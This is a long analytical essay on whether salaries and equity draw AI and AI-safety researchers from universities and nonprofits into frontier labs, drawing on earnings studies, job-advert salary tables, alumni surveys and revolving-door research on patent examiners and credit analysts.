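Defenders of joining a lab disagree about whether pay influences the choice. Carlsmith doesn't list it among his reasons for going to Anthropic. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thinks money and status are the main reason for working at a lab, but that the altruistic reasons would be enough to make it reasonable. If many researchers have both motives, they may sincerely want to help, and labs could still lose some of them by paying less.

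Elmore thinks that hoping for a lab job keeps people quiet. Carlsmith criticised Anthropic sharply before his first day there, but he already had the job, so his example is weak evidence about applicants who are still waiting for an offer.

People disagree less than it seems about whether having a stake in something biases their beliefs about it. Bengio thinks he deceived himself for years out of love for his work, and Thomas readily admits to being biased in many ways. Neither thinks people in AI reason without bias. The remaining dispute is over how far a lab job shifts someone's judgement, how much of the shift is due to money, and whether precautions like Carlsmith's can keep it small.

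Accounts also differ on whether insiders see less risk in the first place. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, his impression was that he worried substantially more about losing control of AI than the typical employee there. But Nolan reported that prominent staff who stayed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's warning. Both could be true, because people who speak up may be more worried than their colleagues.

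Finally, they are less inclined than critics to take an insider's silence as a sign that she has changed her mind. Carlsmith said in advance that he wouldn't feel obliged to speak up every time he disagreed with Anthropic. One reader noticed that his name was missing from a public statement that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. His absence could have been mistaken for opposition, but Carlsmith replied that he did support the right kind of global ban, was unsure about requiring public support, and hadn't had time to think it through.

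## Whether pay draws AI academics into industry

Carlsmith didn't list pay among his reasons for joining Anthropic, but he is only one person. Economists have much better data on AI academics in general, few of whom work on safety. Top pay in industry rose sharply during the 2010s, and a growing share of academics left universities each year, but it's harder to show that they left for the money.

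### What the earnings records show

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data. It followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by matching their publications to confidential US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a closely related field than in any other. Many earlier studies followed researchers only through their publications, which works badly for people who join a company and stop publishing.

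The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The number of AI researchers in academia roughly tripled over the two decades, from about 3,800 to 12,000, but the number in industry grew faster, from about 3,500 to 22,500.

"Industry" here means every employer outside higher education. A safety researcher who left Berkeley for a nonprofit such as METR would count as moving to industry, as would an academic who joined a hospital. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how many people technology companies hired, and an even rougher guide to how many frontier labs hired.

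The pay gap between academia and industry widened sharply among the highest-earning AI researchers. The table shows the annual earnings, in 2015 dollars, needed to be in the top 1% and top 10% of AI researchers in each sector.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1%, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10%, industry | $236,000 | $517,000 |
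| Top 10%, academia | $184,000 | $186,000 |

The gap between the two top-1% figures grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. The $1.5 million figure is probably too low, because the records include income from vested shares and exercised options but leave out unexercised options and later gains on shares. The records also end before ChatGPT came out. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*.

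Very few academics get offers like that. To estimate how much an ordinary move raises pay, Akcigit and colleagues compared AI academics who went to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university job. People who change jobs usually get a raise wherever they go, so a comparison with people who stayed put would have exaggerated the effect of industry. They left out the year just before each move, when job hunting can depress earnings, and looked at the three years after it. Those who went to industry earned 63% more relative to the comparison group. For scientists in all fields, the same method gives 23%.

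Before moving, the academics who left for industry earned about 37% less on average than those who moved between universities, so the 63% relative gain only brought the two groups roughly level (0.63 × 1.63 ≈ 1.03). These starting averages aren't adjusted for age or field, but they suggest that most of the leavers weren't stars and that many were postdocs or other junior staff. The comparison also leaves out anyone who hadn't first spent about four years in academia and anyone who soon went back.

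Leaving academia for industry has become more common but is still rare in any one year. By 2021, about 3.4% of AI academics were moving to industry each year, or roughly 400 out of 12,000. The number of AI researchers in industry, however, rose from about 12,000 to 20,000 during the 2010s. Most of that growth probably came from people who had not left a recorded university job, such as graduates who had lived on stipends, researchers arriving from abroad, and engineers who wrote their first paper at a company.

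### Who leaves

In 2021, 6.6% of AI academics under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. Many people choose between the two sectors before starting an academic career. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at conferences. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. Over the same period, the share at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. That 6-point rise is less than half of academia's 14-point drop, so most of the graduates academia lost went to less well-known employers, which probably paid less.

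Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 who had joined a company or founded a startup between 2004 and 2018. Only one left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. The true numbers were probably higher, since a check of four universities suggested that the search had found about 71% of their AI professors. Updated data in the AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical survey of the field, show that departures fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019.

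Of the 211 departing professors, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded startups. Seventy kept a university affiliation. About two thirds had tenure, so they gave up or risked a very secure job. They were also influential. By 2018, they accounted for almost 19% of citations to AI professors at the universities they left, up from around 5% between 2005 and 2011.

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found the same pattern in publication records. Highly cited researchers and those who worked on deep learning were more likely to move to industry. That fits the idea that companies bid for the researchers they most want. But deep learning is also the branch of AI that benefits most from huge computers, so the researchers working on it also had the most to gain from a company's hardware. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and couldn't separate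 the effect of pay from the effect of access to hardware.

### What happens after they go

Gofman and Jin were mainly interested in how losing AI professors affected the students who remained. They compared the number of AI professors each university had lost with the number of AI startups its graduates founded. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI startups, and the startups they did found raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less early funding. More recent departures had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin think the timing matters because students who enrolled after a professor left never learned from them, while students already on campus had some chance to.

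A local slump fits less well as an explanation, because it would also have hurt startups in other areas of information technology, and those didn't decline. Most of the founders had also set up in a different city. The departures do seem to have deprived students of knowledge, which gives some support to Frazier's worry that labs are draining society of the expertise it needs to govern them. But founding a company is very different from regulating one, and nobody has done the same study for graduates who go into policy.

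AI academics who leave for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after the move, they published about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, while their patents rose more than sixfold from a very low base. Their publishing hadn't been falling behind before they left, which makes it less likely that they had already tired of writing papers. Using different data, Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs and found a similar drop of about 57% after five years.

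It's less clear whether researchers' work gets worse after they move to industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the move brought more citations at first, but that the advantage faded. A later paper by Jurowetzki and others, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), reports that research tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. Some of this may reflect what companies let researchers publish, since a firm that keeps its best results secret makes its researchers look less original than they are.

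### Other reasons to move

Gofman and Jin think money is a likely reason academics leave for industry. They point to pay packages in the millions and to professors' startups, which raised $23 million on average in under two years. They quote Bengio as saying that universities could never match private salaries. He is right, but he stayed at a university for most of his career. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) mentions a New York University academic who had many industry offers and still put the university first.

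Gofman and Jin also grant that companies attracted professors with better computers, bigger datasets and the chance to see their ideas used by huge numbers of people. Yue (2023), who studied AI researchers holding posts in both sectors, adds engineers and interesting technical problems. Neil Thompson said in an MIT Sloan article that deep learning needs so many resources that academics are being priced out of it.

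Companies' computing power grew at about the same time as pay, and for related reasons. According to Akcigit and colleagues, large sets of labelled images, fast graphics chips and better algorithms came together around 2012, and each made the others more useful. Companies with the data and chips could suddenly get much more out of a good researcher, so they built bigger computing clusters and bid up salaries. If that's right, a chart of pay and departures rising together can't show how many people would have left for the computers alone.

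Top salaries alone don't explain the timing of departures very well. Among AI academics under 40, the share leaving universities each year rose from 3.1% at the start of the century to 4.4% in 2010, before top salaries took off, and then to 6.6% by 2021. The earlier rise (42%) was proportionally almost as large as the later one (50%). Something other than million-dollar salaries must have been drawing young researchers out of universities in the 2000s, though pay may still have played a part, since ordinary industry jobs already paid more than academic ones.

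After 2017, departures also shifted towards big, established companies. The yearly share of under-40s moving to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the transformer, a design for AI models that Google researchers published that year and that works best with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Established firms had plenty of both, but they also had money for high salaries, so either resources or pay could explain the shift. Part of it may also come from the definition of an established firm, because Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, and moves there could have switched category. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was too young to count as established.

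The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has argued that slow hiring by universities explains much of the shortage of AI faculty. A graduate who wanted to be a professor but found no opening would end up in industry, and would be counted in the statistics the same way as someone who went for the salary.

The shortage of academic posts must be a large part of why new graduates go into industry. The 84 universities in Gofman and Jin's study had an average of seven AI professors each, or about 590 in total. American universities award about 4,000 PhDs a year in computer science and electrical engineering, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. Only some of those graduates work on AI, and there are other universities, but the 84 could never have hired more than a small fraction of them. Higher academic salaries wouldn't have changed that, and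 with a fixed budget they might have meant fewer posts.

Slow hiring can't explain why tenured professors left, because they already had the scarce academic jobs. It does affect how much harm their departures did. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) reported no measurable effect on startups when a university replaced a departing professor with someone of similar standing. The harm was greater when the professor kept a university position than when they left entirely, partly because the university then couldn't hire a full-time replacement.

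Such joint appointments let academics use a company's computers without giving up their university post. Fortune reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics stay at their university part-time. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. If they have, some academics who wanted a company's computers will have had to leave their university entirely, even if the pay they were offered had not changed.

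### The price of freedom to publish

Economists have a way of thinking about jobs that differ in more than salary. If one job is less pleasant than another, its employer has to pay more to fill it, and the extra pay is a compensating differential. Night shifts are a standard example. For an academic with a company offer, let F be the salary at the firm and U the salary at the university. Let v be the yearly sum that would make up for everything else she'd lose by moving, such as tenure and the freedom to publish, minus what the firm's computers and data are worth to her. She moves if

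> F − U > v

For someone who badly wants the computers, v can be negative, and she would take a pay cut to go.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2010 a firm offers her $50,000 more than her university does and her v is $100,000, so she stays. By 2018 the firm offers $150,000 more, and its computers have become so much better than the university's that her v has dropped to $40,000, so she leaves. Either change alone would have been enough to move her, since $150,000 is more than her old v and $50,000 is more than her new one. There is therefore no good answer to whether she left "because of" pay. A $100,000 raise from the university wouldn't get her back, because the firm would still be offering $50,000 more.

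Applying this to real people requires knowing how much they value what they'd give up. Scott Stern tried to measure this for scientists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not tends to mislead, because employers compete for the ablest scientists with both money and freedom. For example, a brilliant biologist might be offered $100,000 in a job that lets her publish or $120,000 in one that doesn't, while a weaker colleague is offered $70,000 or $84,000. If she takes the job with publishing and he takes the one without, she earns $16,000 more than he does. Freedom to publish then seems to come with higher pay, even though each of them would have to accept a sixth less to have it.

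Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared the offers made to the same person, which controlled for differences in ability. The more an offer allowed a biologist to take part in open science, the less it paid. This was still true among offers from outside academia, so lower pay at universities doesn't fully explain it. The pattern appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding it.

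Stern's finding that biologists accepted lower salaries from employers that let them publish suggests they cared about both money and science, so pay probably affects where some scientists work. But these biologists were choosing jobs more than twenty years ago, in a field where companies didn't have much better equipment than everyone else. In AI, a job at a company may restrict what a researcher publishes and also give her the best tools for research. The restrictions would raise the lowest salary she would accept, while the tools would lower it.

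Roughly compared, pay rose 23% for scientists in general who left academia for industry and 63% for AI researchers, so AI researchers' pay grew by a factor about a third larger (1.63 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.33). They probably didn't need so much more to make up for leaving, since they also got better computers. More likely, companies were bidding against each other for scarce people and paid many of them more than it would have taken to get them out of a university. If so, the industry would have lost fewer researchers by paying somewhat lower salaries across the board than the size of the raises suggests.

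### What it would take to isolate pay

The closest thing to an experiment on these moves relies on the luck involved in peer review. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a top AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, which let the researchers compare accepted and rejected authors with similar ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

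If the matching worked, the two groups were about equally able and equally keen on industry, and differed mainly in how visible they were to recruiters. So demand from companies does move people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But an acceptance changes more than the salary on offer. It also makes an offer more likely, and the offer comes with computers and colleagues as well as pay.

The effect also differed between men and women. For male students, an accepted paper made a job at a top firm more likely but didn't change their chances of a tenure-track post. For female students, it made a tenure-track post more likely but didn't change their chances of a job at a top firm. Firms may have recruited men harder, or women may have had similar offers and turned them down, but one can't tell which without a record of the offers.

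An ideal test would give academics job offers that differ only in pay. Suppose a lab makes the same offer to 200 academics but adds $100,000 a year for half of them, chosen at random. If 60 of the 100 offered more money accept, compared with 45 of the other 100, the extra money accounts for 15 of the 60 acceptances. Labs have little reason to run this experiment, and the academics would be angry if they found out.

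Repeating Stern's study with AI researchers would be more realistic. It would have to record every job offer each person received, including the equity, computing budget and publishing rules, and which one they took. A public programme could also give computing time to academics by lottery. If the winners left for industry less often than the losers, the gap would show how much of the attraction was computing. Surveys can ask people to choose between imaginary jobs that differ only in salary and one other feature. These are cheap to run, but people may not know which job they would take in practice.

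Even a good estimate for AI academics might not hold for safety researchers, because their v, unlike that of most computer scientists, includes what they think the lab is doing to the world. Elmore presumably wouldn't join a lab at any salary. Carlsmith thought Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, so his v may well have been negative. Pay would make the most difference to people who are torn about joining.

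## What safety researchers are paid and where they go

The earnings records of AI academics don't separate out safety researchers, but job adverts show what employers offer them. Many of the main employers are in California, where the law requires all but the smallest to publish a salary range.

### Salaries in job adverts

The table compares safety researchers' base salaries, before equity and bonuses. The lab salaries come from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, and from OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the Frontier Red Team studies what the newest systems can do and how to defend against them. The nonprofit salaries come from METR (2026), Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* and 80,000 Hours' job-board page *Redwood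 Research*.

| Employer | Job | Base salary | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team scientist | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| Redwood Research | Researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | No |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | No |

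On salary alone, these nonprofits have roughly caught up with the labs. METR's range starts about $64,000 below that for Anthropic's alignment researchers but ends $3,000 above it, and METR says it might pay exceptional people much more. Redwood's range is the same as the Frontier Red Team's. However, a lab and a nonprofit with identical ranges might still make the same person quite different offers.

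Both sides have been raising salaries. Anthropic used to offer $315,000 to $340,000 for the alignment job, but by March 2026 it was offering the range in the table. In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing advertised $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026, and the range has gone up again since. METR now promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It could have spent that money on more staff or computing power, so its managers presumably think pay affects whom they can hire.

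Few nonprofits can afford to pay as much as METR. At least one in Berkeley has advertised research jobs at $120,000 to $190,000. Universities mostly pay less than METR too. In 2021, an AI academic needed to earn $186,000 (in 2015 dollars) to be in the top tenth by pay. That is very roughly $250,000 at 2026 prices, below the bottom of METR's range.

Government institutes are very unlikely to match the labs' pay. Most US federal salaries top out a little below $200,000, which limits what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, can offer. Britain's AI Security Institute has to recruit in London, where Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, well above the prime minister's.

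How much more a researcher would earn at Anthropic depends a lot on where they would otherwise work. Anthropic offers higher salaries and more equity than a university or a government institute, but its advantage over METR is mostly equity.

### How equity works

Employers usually give equity either as free shares or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Both vest gradually. Anthropic and OpenAI promise equity in their adverts but don't state how much, or how quickly it vests. American technology companies commonly vest equity over four years, with nothing until the first anniversary, a quarter on that day, and the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments.

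Take a researcher who joins a lab with a grant of 8,000 shares on those terms, at a time when a share is worth $50. The grant is worth $400,000, or $100,000 for each year of work. (The numbers are made up, and they ignore tax.) If she leaves just after her first anniversary, she keeps 2,000 shares and loses 6,000. If she leaves a week before it, she loses all 8,000. What she gives up by leaving just after the anniversary depends on the share price that day:

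| Share price when she leaves | Value of the 2,000 shares she keeps | Value of the 6,000 shares she loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| $50 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $150 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Options to buy shares at $50 would swing more in value. Each option would be worth $100 at a share price of $150, but would have no immediate exercise value at $25.

Now suppose her salary is $400,000 and a nonprofit would pay her the same. When she joined, the lab's total offer was worth $500,000 a year, 25% more than the nonprofit's. If the share price triples, her remaining three years at the lab are worth $700,000 each, or 75% more. Leaving would then cost her $300,000 a year instead of $100,000, even though nobody has made her a new offer. Many companies also give staff fresh grants every year, so people who leave nearly always give up some equity. Equity could therefore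 have a bigger effect on whether researchers stay at a lab than on whether they join one. A study that looked only at why people take lab jobs would miss this.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Some companies periodically arrange for investors to buy shares from staff at a set price. Between these sales, an employee can own valuable shares and still depend on their salary. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can sell whenever they like, though usually only after a wait of several months.

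The sums can be very large. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a lab with 5,000 employees goes public at a value of $1 trillion. If its staff owned 1% of it, they would hold an average of $2 million each, though early employees would have far more than recent ones. If the share price then rose by a fifth, someone with $300,000 of unvested shares would have $60,000 more to lose by leaving.

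When a lab goes public, its employees can become more likely to leave or more likely to stay. An early employee with several million dollars of vested shares can soon afford to work anywhere, even unpaid. Someone who joined last year may still have most of her grant unvested, which gives her a strong reason to stay. If safety researchers left a lab once they could sell their shares, that wouldn't necessarily mean they had become more worried about AI.

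### Where safety researchers work

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 604 people were working full-time on technical AI safety. He put 90 of them, or 15%, at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The largest employer on his list was the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and METR had 31. The university groups on the list had roughly 130 people in total, some of them students.

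The lab figures are probably too low. McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One commenter was surprised that his counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (working out how models reach their answers). He agreed that he might have missed people, since these companies were growing quickly and many of their other staff work on safety some of the time. His list of about 500 policy and governance staff includes nobody at Anthropic, although the company's Frontier Red Team is part of its policy organisation.

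Even if the four companies had twice as many technical safety staff as McAleese estimated, and his other figures were right, their share would be 26%. With three times as many, it would be 34%. In either case, most researchers would still work elsewhere, and most of those people probably earn less than they would at a lab.

Many safety researchers may never have had a lab offer, so the count doesn't show that most have turned down lab money. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show how many people at universities and nonprofits are about to move to a lab or have come from one.

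### What happens to MATS alumni

MATS trains new safety researchers by having them work for about three months with a mentor, who may come from a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in the related field of controlling AI systems that might misbehave, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

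Only 46% of the alumni answered, so about 85 didn't. People who had left the field had less reason to reply to a survey about it. If a quarter of those 85 had gone to work on making AI more capable, the share of all alumni doing that work would be 14%.

The categories also count an alignment job at Anthropic the same as one at a nonprofit, which hides the difference that matters most here. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, although two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at Anthropic, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The distinction between safety work and other lab work is evidently unclear even to people doing it.

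When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it had trained 446 fellows and said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It gave no response rate or breakdown by employer for this more recent figure. Both figures suggest that most alumni stay in the field, but neither shows how many work at the labs.

The 2024 survey contains a little evidence about money. MATS paid fellows $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without pay. That share is high, but three months without pay is much easier to accept than a career without it. One respondent, who was about to pause a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic, explained at some length how the work could help with alignment, then mentioned the experience of working at a frontier lab, and finished with "build career capital, savings, etc." Another found living on short-term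 grants too stressful.

An independent researcher who has relied on grants could value a lab job mainly because it is permanent, and might be just as happy with a permanent nonprofit job at half the pay. People in that position aren't comparing METR's salary with Anthropic's.

### What hiring managers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Their main complaint was that employers had plenty of promising junior candidates, and sometimes the money to hire them, but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get internal approval to hire.

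Labs had another reason not to recruit from outside. They treat building safety measures into their products as a separate job from safety research, and they often give that job to engineers who already know the company's systems.

MATS's write-up doesn't mention pay, or nonprofits losing candidates to labs that offered more. That is only weak evidence that nonprofits don't lose candidates this way, because the interviews were about which skills employers needed and how to train people in them. But a shortage of senior researchers would help explain why some salary ranges go up to $850,000. Pay probably influences where these few senior researchers work more than where junior ones do, since senior researchers are more likely to have several offers. A junior researcher with one offer will usually take it, whether it comes from a lab or a nonprofit.

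When a nonprofit loses a senior researcher, it loses her supervision as well as her own research. If she could have supervised four juniors, the nonprofit may have to turn them away, and some may then go to a lab because it has someone to manage them. The pay of a few senior people could therefore affect where many others work, including people who never considered pay.

### Researchers who left the labs or stayed away

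Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in late August 2026, wrote that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time. According to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Engels had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought the chance of AI causing enormous harm within five years was frighteningly high. At METR he planned to study why attempts to align AI fail and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

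Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai also resigned from Google DeepMind, worried that AI was advancing faster than alignment research.

Engels's case is the most informative of the three because he is known to have had other offers. He could have worked at any of three companies but chose a nonprofit that had no equity to offer. It is harder to say how much he gave up. Judging by METR's salaries, he may not have taken much of a pay cut apart from the equity, and neither he nor Benton has said what his shares were worth or how many had vested.

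Other people choose not to join the labs. Frazier, who is at the University of Texas, wrote his essay about that choice with Bharat Chandar of Stanford. They say that friends and colleagues have left academic posts, including at both of those universities, and they use the name "Silicon Tower" for the place where AI expertise is collecting. Besides higher pay, they describe the labs as offering knowledge that people who study AI from outside give up. Lab staff use models months before the public can, and AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day a typical OpenAI researcher works.

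These cases show that some people will give up a lab's pay, but not how common that is, because departures over safety get far more attention than arrivals. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) covered Benton and Engels in the same week that Coxon resigned. A move from METR to Anthropic is much less likely to make the news, and a researcher who thinks about leaving Anthropic but stays for the equity probably tells nobody.

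### What stated motives can show

People who take lab jobs rarely say they did it for the money, which would be awkward to admit in a field full of people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Even an honest answer could be misleading about why they took the job.

A hypothetical researcher has offers from METR and Anthropic at the same salary. She values METR's independence at $200,000 a year and Anthropic's models and colleagues at $150,000, so she would choose METR. If Anthropic adds equity worth $100,000 a year, its advantages total $250,000, and she chooses Anthropic. When asked why, she says she went for the models and colleagues. This is true, since they mattered more to her than the equity did, but she would have chosen METR without the equity.

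The same problem applies to people who leave. Benton's reasons for joining METR are about oversight, and there's no reason to doubt them. If METR had still been paying its 2024 salaries, he might have joined anyway or found another way to act on the same concerns. He doesn't discuss his pay in his essay, and he may not know what he would have done.

Stated motives can still help rule out explanations for where researchers work. If a researcher says she joined a lab to use its unreleased models, but stays after the lab takes away her access, something else must be keeping her there.

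Rejected job offers are better evidence, especially when their terms are known. METR may already have some of this evidence. It has raised its salaries at least twice since 2024, so it could check whether lab researchers accepted its offers more often after each raise. The comparison would be rough, because METR hires few people and alarm about AI was growing over the same period.

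## Whether the hope of an industry job changes how people judge that industry

Lab pay could also influence researchers outside the labs who hope to join one later. An evaluator at a nonprofit, a government tester or a professor may have to judge the safety of a model built by a company they would like to work for. No one seems to have studied how this affects their judgement, but economists have studied the same conflict in other professions, where people often move between an industry and the bodies that regulate, rate or check it. They call this movement the revolving door.

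### Two opposite predictions

The capture account predicts that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The skills account predicts that they get tougher, because if companies want people who know the rules well and do careful work, officials will work harder to show those qualities.

Kempf (2017), in a draft of *The Job Rating Game*, expresses the skills account as a small model. A credit analyst, who judges how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, chooses how much effort e to put into her ratings. Effort makes the ratings more accurate, though luck also matters, and an investment bank hires every analyst whose accuracy exceeds some standard. Let p(e) be her chance of getting the bank job, G what she would gain from it over her lifetime, and C(e) what the effort costs her. She works up to the point where

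> C′(e) = p′(e) × G

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the expected gain from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank job is worth an extra $500,000 and that another month of careful work raises her chance of getting it from 7% to 9%. The month is then worth 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 to her, or $20,000 if the pay gap doubles.

If a generous rating would raise her chance by the same two points, it would also be worth $10,000. A larger pay gap therefore strengthens the incentive for whichever behaviour employers reward, so the size of lab salaries alone can't show whether outside evaluators will be too lenient or especially careful.

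Kempf's model also implies that the incentive is strongest for people with about an even chance of getting the job. Someone who is certain to get it, or certain not to, gains little by working harder.

Both accounts are difficult to test because the people who leave for industry may always have been more lenient or more able than their colleagues. The better studies therefore try to compare different judgments by the same person.

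### Favours for a future employer

The most detailed evidence of capture comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million patent decisions with the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these are law firms, which file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. Supervisors usually approve decisions with little scrutiny, so even junior examiners have a lot of discretion.

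About 63% of all applications succeeded. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm's applications 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a model that, in simplified form, is

> leniency = θ × (wish to work at the firm) + what the firm deserves + other influences

Capture means θ is above zero. But an examiner might want to work at a firm because its applications are good. She would then approve many of them and later join the firm, even if θ were zero.

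Several tests make that explanation unlikely. The strictest comparison accounts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success. Examiners also couldn't easily pick simple cases from a favourite firm, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within small specialist units. Examiners who left were about 5 points more generous to other firms in their future employer's postcode too, as one would expect if they were hoping for a job in that area. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 points in years when private hiring was weak and 16 points when it was strong.

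One test uses the universities that examiners attended. Examiners who left the patent office tended to take jobs near their old university, and before leaving they had granted more patents to firms near it. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. All of them had chosen their universities before judging any applications, so a firm's good applications can't have caused the preference for nearby firms.

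The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often than they cited other patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Credit analysts sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that, before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of the company they were about to join. They didn't inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism can't explain the inflation. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the company's credit. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

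### When employers reward careful work

Kempf studied a different group of analysts and found mostly the opposite. Kempf's (2019) summary of the finished *Job Rating Game* describes 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. Between 2000 and 2009, they rated securities built from mortgages and other loans, and 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that did business with Moody's. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's made to ratings that turned out to be wrong.

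Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to get a job at one of these banks. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which Moody's correction team couldn't influence.

That could mean banks hired the best analysts. Kempf therefore looked at how the same analyst's work changed when a bank job became more likely, for example because banks suddenly needed more staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of being hired made the analyst's ratings 38–44% more accurate. This suggests the prospect of the job made analysts work harder.

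But analysts also had a reason to favour particular banks. Being optimistic about a bank's deal made a job at that bank more likely, although being optimistic in general didn't help them get hired. Kempf thinks accuracy mattered more overall, partly because analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating. Comparing colleagues can't reveal a bias they all share, however. An analyst could have been the most accurate at an agency and still been too generous, and ratings of mortgage securities in those years were notoriously too generous.

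Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also seem to gain from being tough. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

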